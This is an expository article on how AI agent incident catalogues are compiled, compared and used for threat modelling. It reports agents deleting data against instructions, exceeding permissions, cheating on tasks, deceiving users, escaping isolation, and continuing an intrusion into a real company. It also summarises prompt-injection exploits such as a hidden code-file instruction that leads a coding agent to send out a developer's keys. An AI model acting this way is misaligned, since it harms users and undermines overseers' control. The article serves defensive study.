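# Catalogues of AI agent security incidents: how they are compiled, what the recorded breaches share, and their use in threat modelling

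## What counts as an AI agent security incident

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, using access that a person or organisation has delegated to it. A coding agent, for instance, reads a repository, edits files and runs commands, while an office assistant searches a mailbox and answers messages. Since 2025, researchers, security firms and volunteers have compiled dozens of public lists of cases in which attackers used such systems for their own ends, or in which the systems did damage without an attacker. These lists usually call each entry an "incident", but the entries differ widely. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records, includes both a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database and EchoLeak, a crafted email with which researchers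 showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data. Somebody lost real data in the deletion, but nobody has documented a customer harmed by EchoLeak.

### More than a model

An agent can act for longer than a chatbot or an image classifier and affect more systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, adopts a European Union definition under which agents "fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks". When a classifier mislabels a photograph, an investigator has one input and one output to examine, whereas an agent leaves a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads, and the mistake may lie in any of them or only in their combination. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that judging an agent's security requires examining its whole course of action, across all its parts, because checks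 on single actions miss their combined effect.

The model is only one part of an AI agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the others: a system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the model should behave; scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes on its outputs; and tools, which may be anything from a browser to a bank account. Kumar and colleagues treat agent failures as system failures because the model's actions have consequences only in combination with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

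*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which an attacker hid an instruction in a code file. The agent read the file while working, followed the instruction, collected secret keys from the developer's machine and sent them out with ping, a network utility. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping. Removing the hidden text, blocking access to the keys or requiring approval for ping would have prevented the leak. Each of the eleven exploits the paper examines breaks at least two established principles of secure design. The cases were chosen to support a position, so this count doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it is consistent with the paper's advice to treat the model as an untrusted component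 and enforce limits outside it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs.

The hidden instruction in that exploit is an indirect prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in content an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file, and that the agent then follows. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the content it has fetched as a single stream of text, in which nothing reliably marks the parts that carry authority. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers dealt with by keeping commands separate from data. That separation is harder with agents because, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent often has to take on new instructions as it works in order to be useful. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow the setup guide in a repository wants it to act on instructions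 it finds in a file.

Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A server supplies a written description of each tool, which the model reads to decide when and how to use it. These descriptions can therefore endanger an agent, as can ordinary bugs in the server's software. Ezell and colleagues mention innocuous-looking tools whose descriptions contain an injected instruction, for example to send a user's data to an attacker.

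### From flaw to harm

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. The public numbering system for software vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a dictionary of flaws in specific code bases. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish a record for each, so that people discussing a flaw can be confident they mean the same one. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. A CVE number shows that a flaw exists and where, but not that anyone has exploited it. The scheme also suits some flaws better than others. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that weaknesses in AI are often independent of the particular model, so one kind of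 attack may work on many systems and belong to no single code base.

A demonstration goes further than a report of a flaw because a researcher carries out the attack and shows that it works. The researcher typically uses a test account, and the attack harms no real party.

Authorities disagree on what counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. The paper classes events that could plausibly lead to any of these harms as hazards, along with near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

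The European Union's cybersecurity directive, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS 2, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It defines a near miss as an event that could have done so but was prevented or did not happen. Neither definition mentions injury or loss. Several of the US federal definitions in NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* are broader still, covering breaches of an organisation's own acceptable-use policy and events that only threaten a system.

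These definitions come apart on quite ordinary cases. Suppose a firm gives an office agent access to its mail and its customer records. On a plain reading of the wording:

| Event | OECD terms | NIS 2 terms | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher shows on a test account that a crafted email makes the agent leak data | Hazard | Vulnerability | No |
| An attacker sends such an email and a filter stops the agent | Hazard (near miss) | Near miss | No |
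| An attacker copies an access token and never uses it | Hazard, unless the leak itself violates a right | Incident | Arguable |
| An attacker uses the token to steal customers' money | Incident | Incident | Yes |
| The agent wipes the customer records by mistake and the firm loses business | Incident | Incident | Yes |

Realised harm, in the last column, means that a real party suffered a real consequence. Kumar and colleagues apply this test to all 487 records in their registry, and 184 pass. Applying the test takes judgement in cases like the copied token. In one research project, investigators found 11,908 exposed credentials that still worked, and the affected vendors had to revoke or replace keys. Kumar and colleagues coded the harm as realised. They did the same for a demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Well-intentioned research can still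 harm other people, so it makes sense to record how an event became public separately from its effects.

There is no agreed boundary between a near miss and an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved questions, along with whether the same failure recurring in many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many. The only thing the various usages reliably share is that an incident is something that happened, whereas a vulnerability is a condition that may go unnoticed for years.

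### The part the agent played

Records differ just as much in the role the agent plays. In many of them, an attacker targets the agent, either to steal from it or to turn its access against its owner, as in the Claude Code exploit. A defender then wants to know how the attacker's influence reached the agent and what the agent could do as a result.

Some incidents involve no attacker. The Replit agent had the access to delete a database and did so despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A filter against hostile input would not have stopped it. The deletion fits the NIS 2 definition of an incident, since data became unavailable and the definition does not require an adversary. Bieringer and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "AI security incident" for events caused by attacks. A team that relies only on lists using this narrower definition will miss failures like this one.

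An attacker may also use an agent as a tool against others. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who use AI to automate malware production and write phishing messages that mimic official ones. The victim need not run any AI. Bieringer and colleagues call this offensive use and separate it from AI security, but by their count six of nine databases include it. A team that wants to know how someone could subvert its own agent will learn little from such records, which are more relevant to how quickly and cheaply attackers can target the team's other systems.

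Some events are hard to sort this way. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents running with reduced safeguards got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christodorescu and colleagues cite the case as one in which agents themselves exploited the systems meant to confine them. It was a failure of OpenAI's own agents and also an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. A catalogue that allows only one label per incident has to leave out one of these descriptions.

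### Harm first or compromise first

The disagreement over definitions comes from two professions, AI safety and AI security, that protect different parties. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and intentional adversarial actions to security. Pustozerova and colleagues write that safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders.

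Safety reporting starts from harm, recording who was harmed and how, because people injured by an AI system need the injury on record whatever its cause. One heading in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* is "AI incidents start with harm". Security teams want to act sooner. An intruder who has copied a token may have done no visible damage yet, and that is when replacing the token helps. Security reporting therefore starts from the compromise and covers the attacker, the way in and the flaw that let the attacker through.

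Reports of AI harms and reports of security flaws do not convert easily into each other. Bieringer and colleagues reviewed the 29 fields of the OECD's common format for AI incidents and found none about a threat actor or that actor's capabilities. Reports of harm can usually be published at once, but publishing an unrepaired flaw may alert more attackers, so security researchers first tell only those who can build a defence or withdraw the product.

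Laws also differ on whether an incident requires harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the duty is triggered by harm rather than compromise, so flaws like EchoLeak fall outside it unless they lead to such harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires harm for some incidents but not others. In the text that Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can qualify without any injury, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

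The division between accidents and attacks is harder to maintain for agents than for older software. An agent that misreads its user and an agent that obeys a planted instruction can run the same command with the same credentials and destroy the same files. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore aim to block prohibited actions whatever their cause. Someone who defends an agent has reason to read both literatures, though their counts measure different things.

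### Threat models

A threat model describes what a system must protect, who or what could harm it and how, and which controls are meant to prevent that harm. Christodorescu and colleagues write one for agents in general. It covers the files, commands, network connections and stored data that the agent can reach or alter. The adversary controls some of what the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, but doesn't need access to the AI model's internals or an earlier break-in. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the AI model as untrusted. They instead trust the operating system, a sandbox that confines the agent, and a reference monitor that checks each requested action against a policy before it runs. The security guarantee no longer holds if the policy permits too much or the agent finds a way around the monitor.

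Whether an event counts as a security incident also depends on the threat model. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that this is true when an agent faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from a user who was fully entitled to give it.

A catalogue of past incidents, most of them in other people's systems, may still teach a good deal to someone anticipating threats to their own. Agents combine tools, data sources and sub-agents while they run, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during development or testing, and a real incident may be the first time anyone sees them. But the combination that failed may have been peculiar to one firm's setup on one day. In that case, another firm cannot assume that it will meet the same combination, or that it is safe because its own combination is missing from the catalogue.

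## The public catalogues and what each one counts

The public catalogues that cover AI agents range from a few dozen entries to nearly 19,000. The largest is a general repository, which records harm from all kinds of AI and now covers agents as well as chatbots, driverless cars and deepfakes. Security teams also consult registers of software flaws, and since 2025 several companies and individuals have started lists for agents alone. The compilers disagree about what to include and what one entry represents, so a bigger catalogue doesn't necessarily contain more events involving agents.

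### General repositories

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the AI Incident Database, whose early entries include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that caused a market crash. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors record allegations from public documents and do not adjudicate every claim. They file all reports about an incident under one number. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count from March 2026 of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports each. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, ending at 1618.

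The AI Incident Database's leaderboard credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, so coverage depends a good deal on what Atherton comes across. In an appeal for funds aimed at governance, risk and compliance companies, the database offered sponsors early access to its data and direct input into its development. These companies sell help with managing AI risk, so they have an interest in how the record develops.

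AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. Its curators accept cases involving ordinary algorithms as well as AI, including those that drew public controversy. Each entry summarises a case and links to media reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AI Incident Database on 17 June 2026.

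The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is far larger because software collects its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, about 1,300 more than two months earlier. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in three months. Part of the difference is that the monitor also counts hazards, and its threshold can be low. One entry from September 2026 is about a warning from China's minister of state security on AI and national security.

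MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, and adds no events of its own. MIT says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but still advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative because people submit the underlying reports voluntarily. The tracker also gives a sense of how little of the general record concerns agents, since systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents by MIT's figures.

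### Registers of flaws and attack techniques

CVE counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw used against a thousand companies still has only one number. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, publishes its own security advisories, including some for flaws without a CVE number. Both collections hold hundreds of thousands of records, nearly all about software unrelated to AI, so readers can't infer anything about agents from the totals. The collections are useful for looking up particular components, such as the framework an agent runs on or an MCP server it connects to.

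The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, is much smaller. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its site, all from 2022 and 2023, along with ten reports of concrete cases. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which develops AVID, uses "vulnerability" more broadly than the CVE Program does, since its categories include ethics and performance as well as security. One of the ten reports describes a model that gave biased ratings to the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]". Such a model can fail this way without being attacked, and a security team would probably not look for the problem under "vulnerability".

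MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE Program, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The accompanying case studies include both real attacks and exercises by researchers. They show how an attack proceeds step by step, but a count of them would mix real incidents with tests. Much of the material is older than today's agents. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, in which convolutional neural networks, used mainly to recognise images, were among the most frequent targets.

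### Lists devoted to agents

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* is the catalogue of 487 records that Kumar and colleagues describe. The company calls it "CVE for agent incidents" and promises one permanent number per event, with a source and an exact quotation. But Kumar and colleagues say that one record may cover a single event, a whole campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability, and that a malware campaign counts once however many people downloaded the malware. They disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells agent-security products. Such a vendor gains if agents look dangerous, though the registry separates realised harm from demonstrations, which works against exaggeration.

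The Orca AI Incident Archive appeared in September 2026 on the site of OrcaRouter, a commercial gateway that companies use to send requests to AI models. Of the archive's 354 records, 138 are incidents, and the rest are 85 pieces of research, 70 policy items, 46 vulnerabilities and 15 threat reports, according to *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), a report by the Japanese technology site TECH+. The archive's compilers confirmed actual damage in 127 of the records and rated 45 as critical.

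The share of records involving harm is similar in the two lists, at 36% in the Orca archive and 38% in the registry. This is probably a coincidence, because the two lists cover different kinds of records. The registry includes 44 records of physical machines that act autonomously without generative AI, 43 of which involved realised harm. Policy items make up a fifth of the Orca archive, but the registry has no category for them.

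METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a much narrower list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, such as cheating on a task or exceeding its permissions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a new model. All 21 are from Anthropic, which reflects its willingness to publish more than how its agents compare with others. METR staff chose cases from their own tests that they considered interesting. They had found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating, and they left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

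Most of METR's cases involve no attacker, and the list is useful mainly to people who want to know how an agent might evade oversight. Twenty-five cases involve both overreach and deception, but in none of them did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them, but acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more severe cases.

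Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live dashboard by the security blogger Paolo Passeri, tracks reports of agents that escaped their isolation, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorisation. Passeri counts each event once in the overall total but lists it under every company and technique involved, so the bars in a chart can add up to more than the number of events.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published the OWASP Agentic Top 10, a list of ten risk categories for agent applications, in December 2025. Its volunteers also keep a tracker of agent exploits and incidents, and publish quarterly round-ups of cases. Emmanuel Guilherme's index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, uses the same ten categories, along with OWASP's separate list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS. With over 7,000 entries, it is the largest of the security lists. It covers all generative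 AI, has a column for CVE numbers, and uses a severity scale that runs down to "info", so many entries may well describe flaws or minor notices that involved no harm.

The main catalogues compare as follows:

| Catalogue and publisher | Scope | Unit counted | Evidence rule | Size and date | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (Responsible AI Collaborative) | Harm or near harm from any AI | Incident, with all its reports | Public reports, without a ruling on each claim | 1,505 on 17 June 2026; numbering later reached 1628 | Non-profit seeking sponsors in the compliance industry |
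| AIAAIC | AI, algorithms and automation | Incident or controversy | Public sources, chiefly media | 2,249 on 17 June 2026 | Independent project |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards from any AI | Cluster of news articles | Reputable news outlets | About 18,935 in November 2026 | Intergovernmental body with foundation support |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AI Incident Database | Reclassified incident | Same as the AI Incident Database | 1,366 in March 2026 | University using a classifier from Arcola AI |
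| AVID (AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance) | Security, ethics and performance flaws in AI | Vulnerability or report | Contributors' submissions | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in 2026 | Non-profit |
| Agent Incident Registry (Enkrypt AI) | Agents as actors, targets or sources of harm | Event, campaign, advisory or flaw | Retrieved source and exact quotation | 487 on 5 September 2026 | Sells agent-security products |
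| Orca archive (OrcaRouter) | Security of AI agents | Incident, study, policy item, flaw or threat report | Reported cases | 354 on 23 September 2026 | Sells access to an AI gateway |
| METR's list | Agents acting against users' intentions | Single case, in a test or in real use | Own tests, public documents, company disclosures | 44 in 2026 | Non-profit to which developers give model access |
| Hackmageddon dashboard (Paolo Passeri) | Agents that escaped or exceeded their authority | Event | Published reports | Live count, launched October 2026 | Personal blog that takes donations |
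| Emmanuel Guilherme's index | Security of generative AI and agents | Entry, some with a CVE number | Public disclosure | Over 7,000 in 2026 | Personal project |

### Why the totals differ so much

Scope explains much of the spread in totals, since a list of every harm from AI will be longer than a list of agents that deceived their users. But two catalogues with the same scope can still reach different totals if they divide events differently. The OECD monitor, for example, has several entries on the security problems of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, from January, covers about 1,800 installations that leaked credentials and other data. *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* followed in February. *Global Security Risks and Attacks Linked to OpenClaw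 AI Agent*, from April, covers malicious plugins, prompt injection and the bans that followed.

Whether those are three incidents depends on the purpose of the count. Someone who tracks news would count three developments, each with its own coverage. A CVE analyst would open a record for each flaw in OpenClaw's code, but none for an owner who had left an installation open to the internet. For the registry, Kumar and colleagues would combine reports of the same campaign and add a separate record for a later exploitation only if it had its own source and raised its own question of harm. Someone studying the effects on users might count the exposed installations, of which there were tens of thousands.

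The catalogues also draw on each other. The 17 kinds of source that Kumar and colleagues searched include incident databases and CVE records, and every incident in the MIT tracker comes from the AI Incident Database. Adding up the catalogues' totals would therefore count many events more than once.

### How far two repositories overlap

A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that one good catalogue is not enough, even though catalogues copy from one another. They took the incidents with "agent" in the title from two hand-curated repositories, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found that only six appeared in both. The two sets together contain 30 distinct incidents, so the overlap is 20%. A team that read only the AI Incident Database would miss 14 of the 30, and one that read only AIAAIC would miss ten.

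This sample is small and depends on how editors word their titles. If one editor writes "agent" and another names the product, a title search may find the incident in only one repository. Wang and colleagues also ran a broader search, using the names of 98 agent products, the repositories' "agentic" tags, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. It returned 979 records, 29 of which they removed as duplicates. About 3% of the remaining 950 incidents appeared in both repositories, an even lower share than in the title test.

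The broader search also missed incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found that 23 met their criteria, which suggests it missed roughly 230 incidents in all. Some of these may match incidents already found in another repository, so the true overlap could be higher than 3%. Even so, neither figure gives a team much reason to rely on a single repository.

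Finding the agent incidents in a general repository also takes a lot of reading. Wang and colleagues rejected 255 of the 950 candidates after checking the sources, including 135 because the system was not an agent. They rejected these even with a broad definition, which includes low-autonomy systems for comparison. Their paper opens with a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist. The remaining 695 incidents are therefore not directly comparable with the registry's 487, which exclude most cases where a chatbot only said something.

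### Attackers who use AI agents

Several catalogues include cases in which attackers used AI against other people's systems. The site *AI Hacking Incidents* is devoted to such cases and has 289 entries from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. Each entry is one operation that a model provider, security firm, government or news outlet has made public, and in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. The site classifies 25 of the operations as run by AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous, and 197 as carried out by a human with AI assistance.

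Assistance includes many uses of AI that have nothing to do with agents. All five entries from 2023 involve faked faces or voices, including a cloned voice in a sham kidnapping. Five entries from February 2024 concern state-linked hacking groups that used ChatGPT. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in none of the entries from 2023 or 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026 so far. The site's compilers caution that these counts of published reports reflect what people noticed and wrote up.

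The compilers also grade the evidence that AI was involved. They rate 146 entries as confirmed because the model provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator has stated that AI was used and has evidence, such as recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model. In another 110, a credible firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code, and 33 are only suspected. A "confirmed" grade means that attackers used AI, but not necessarily that AI ran the attack. Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and the compilers know of the remaining 31 only through an incident database. This lack of outside corroboration is perhaps unavoidable, since the company that runs the model is often the only party besides the attacker that can see the prompts.

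The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-linked group using Claude Code. The OECD monitor's entry, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), puts the automated share of the tactical work at 80–90% and treats the resulting breaches as confirmed. The AI Incident Database records the same campaign as Incident 1263, and its page *AI agent systems* lists 34 reports about it. Its editors write that the group "reportedly" used Claude Code, in keeping with their policy of recording allegations. Both entries trace back to Anthropic's disclosure, but a reader who saw them separately might think the evidence for one was stronger.

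In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a data breach carried out by an AI agent. Markovic (2026) writes in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* that the agent scanned generic files for weaknesses and then logged in to a company's network. It searched an application until it found a flaw, which it used to change personal data and reach invoices. This account comes from the company's own notification, which the regulator had not yet analysed. The AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, said that one notification could not establish a trend. By comparison, the AEPD counted 375 breach notifications from private organisations in its June report (AEPD, 2026).

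It isn't clear how independently the agent acted. Markovic describes it as acting on its own. In *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, however, Muncaster (2026) quotes the regulator's statement that the agent served "as an instrument" for linking the attack's phases, and infers that a human attacker was behind it. Both descriptions could be accurate if a person chose the target and left the steps to the agent. Muncaster also quotes Simon Phillips of the security firm CybaVerse, who thinks the case implies that somebody bypassed an advanced model's safeguards. That goes beyond the evidence, since the regulator mentioned only a "known language model", and some well-known models have few safeguards to bypass.

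A record like this is useful to defenders of any system, with or without AI. The attack on the Spanish company succeeded through a login and a flaw in an application, so Pérez Bes gave the familiar advice to limit access, hold less data, fix vulnerabilities, control suppliers and prepare to respond. According to the regulator, AI lets attackers use known techniques faster and at larger scale, and adapt them more readily, so defenders have less time to notice and contain an intrusion.

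A company that deploys an agent has those concerns too, but it also needs to know whether a stranger's email could redirect the agent and what the agent's permissions would then allow. The Spanish case provides no evidence on either point, because the agent was doing what its operator wanted. The same is true of the espionage campaign, though it was relevant to Anthropic, which had to ask how customers could misuse its product.

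Some records of attackers' AI use concern deployers directly. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes thefts of access to cloud-hosted models, in which criminals run up usage on somebody else's account, and a March 2025 case in which somebody fed fraudulent prompts to aixbt, a cryptocurrency agent. Tests that go wrong are also relevant. The AI Incident Database's page *AI agent system developers* describes a cybersecurity evaluation by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose domain matched that of a fictional target. The model extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data, and across four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. For the company, this was an intrusion much like any other. Markovic reports that a misconfiguration had left the test environment in Anthropic's evaluation incidents connected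 to the open internet, a detail more useful to people who run agents.

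## How a report becomes a record

People who compile catalogues seldom witness the incidents, so they work from published accounts. They have to decide which accounts to believe, which describe the same event, and how to label what happened. Kumar and colleagues explain how they made these decisions for the Agent Incident Registry, so readers can follow a case from the first search to the finished entry.

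### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, CVE records, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, threat intelligence, academic demonstrations, and press, court and regulatory records. They found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and the registry's curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The data released with the paper show which candidates went into each record, so anyone can check a merger.

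Kumar and colleagues admitted a candidate to the registry only if they could retrieve at least one source and quote a passage from it, word for word, that established the event or the demonstrated flaw. They preferred an account from the vendor, the researcher, a court or a regulator. When the original source was unavailable, they accepted a secondary report but rated the record as medium-confidence. Of the 487 records, 30 have this rating. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so they are quarantined and left out of all the statistics until one is found. The registry also excludes some well-documented cases as out of scope, such as deepfakes, disputes over training data, and jailbreaks that only made a model write something forbidden.

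The quotation rule keeps out rumours, but a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a project that collects agent incidents to reproduce them, cites a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A compiler could have quoted the headline accurately and still recorded an agent failure that never happened.

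Looking for the broadcaster's account would have exposed the problem, which is a good reason to prefer first-hand sources. But a company that investigates itself may favour one explanation over another. Atherton and McGregor warn editors of the AI Incident Database that people who write primary sources can be protecting themselves from blame. They think the strongest records often combine primary sources with independent journalism.

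### Grading the evidence

The registry's confidence rating mostly reflects how close the source was to the event. *AI Hacking Incidents* instead grades how well the evidence supports the claim that the attackers used AI. It labels a case "confirmed" only when there is direct evidence, "strong" when a credible firm has inferred AI use, and "suspected" when the case depends on the attacker's own boast.

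The two systems can rate the same document differently. Suppose a security firm concludes from the comments in a piece of malware's code that an AI agent wrote it. The firm's report could support a high-confidence record under the registry's rules, because it is the original source and contains a suitable quotation. *AI Hacking Incidents* would grade the case as "strong" and no higher, because nobody observed the AI at work. The second rating is more informative for a reader who wants to know whether AI was involved at all. Neither rating measures how much damage the attack did.

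### Five separate questions

Once a record is in the registry, Kumar and colleagues code it in several independent fields. The table shows the main fields, with the Replit deletion and EchoLeak as examples. The harm and autonomy codes for these two cases come from Kumar and colleagues, and the other codes follow from their definitions.

| Field | What it records | Replit deletion | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
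| Disclosure route | Whether the event became public as an attack seen in the wild, a failure without an attacker, a vulnerability report or a research demonstration | Failure without an attacker | Vulnerability report |
| Causal role | Whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or somebody merely elicited a response | Agent acted | Agent acted |
| Realised harm | Whether a real party suffered a real consequence | Yes | No |
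| Autonomy | The most independent action the agent took during the event | Semi-autonomous | Assistant |
| Attack surface | Which of 12 kinds of system the event involved | Coding agent | Enterprise assistant |

The autonomy label depends on what the agent did in the incident, not on how the vendor advertises the product. EchoLeak is labelled "assistant" because Copilot retrieved the hostile email during a conversation the user had started. The Replit agent ran several damaging commands without approval for each one, but it was working on a task the user had given it, so it is labelled "semi-autonomous". Kumar and colleagues' example of "fully autonomous" is Remoteli, a bot that kept choosing and publishing posts with nobody checking them. A fourth label, "approval-gated copilot", covers agents that need a person's explicit confirmation before a consequential step.

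An incident's code for disclosure route doesn't always predict its code for harm. An attack in the wild may fail, and five of the registry's vulnerability reports and research demonstrations had real consequences. One demonstration led to more than 30,000 genuine downloads and use in company repositories.

The causal role is often hard to decide. Kumar and colleagues marked it as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the total. One of their rules is that an agent has acted if it fetches something from the internet, the fetch has consequences, and no person made a choice in between. Someone else might reasonably call the same behaviour an ordinary software bug in which the agent made no decision.

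Kumar and colleagues also map the records to the OWASP Agentic Top 10. They consider 451 records to be in scope and give each about two codes on average. For 175 of these records, the codes come entirely from automatic rules, which rely mainly on the record's other fields. A mistake in one of those fields can therefore carry over into the OWASP code, so agreement between the field and the code is weak evidence that either is right.

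### Checking the labels

One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, then reviewed all 487 records. Such a review catches omissions and inconsistencies, but it can't show how often two people working separately would choose the same label, because a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report no figure for agreement between coders.

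A small study of other labels suggests the missing figure could matter. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, using the same instructions. MIT measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The reviewers scored 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and 0.31 on the severity of harm. MIT attributes the disagreements partly to incomplete reports and to categories that require judgement. The registry's coders may well agree more often about harm, since they have the simpler task of recording only whether it occurred.

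MIT ran its study mainly to find out whether language models could replace human reviewers, since the tracker already uses a model to classify every incident. The two reviewers worked separately, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. MIT compared eight models against that consensus. Several did at least as well as the human baseline on severity, cause and broad type of risk, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After MIT added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five of the tracker's classification schemes.

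This result is encouraging about cost and speed, but the standard is fairly low because a model can match two experts who agree only weakly and still be unreliable. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because MIT compared them with the reviewers' consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. Each reviewer would probably have agreed more often with a consensus they had helped to write than with their colleague. MIT also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it tested them. It plans a larger study in which it will hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

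A model can classify the same incident differently on repeated runs. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average, Opus 4.6 gave consistent ratings 94% of the time, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, did so 69% of the time.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses two models from different companies to label each incident independently and a third to settle disagreements, which it had to do for 134 incidents. The first two models' agreement score was 0.88 on questions about the adversary but 0.65 on what the agent had decided. The agent's decision is harder to classify, probably because news reports often describe what an agent did without explaining how it came to do it. Two models can also agree on the wrong answer if they read the same misleading article.

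Disagreements over how to classify an incident are worth recording as well as resolving. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses three models to classify 6,639 incidents and marks how far the models agreed on each one. Users can then exclude the contested cases and check whether a pattern still holds.

### Where one incident ends and another begins

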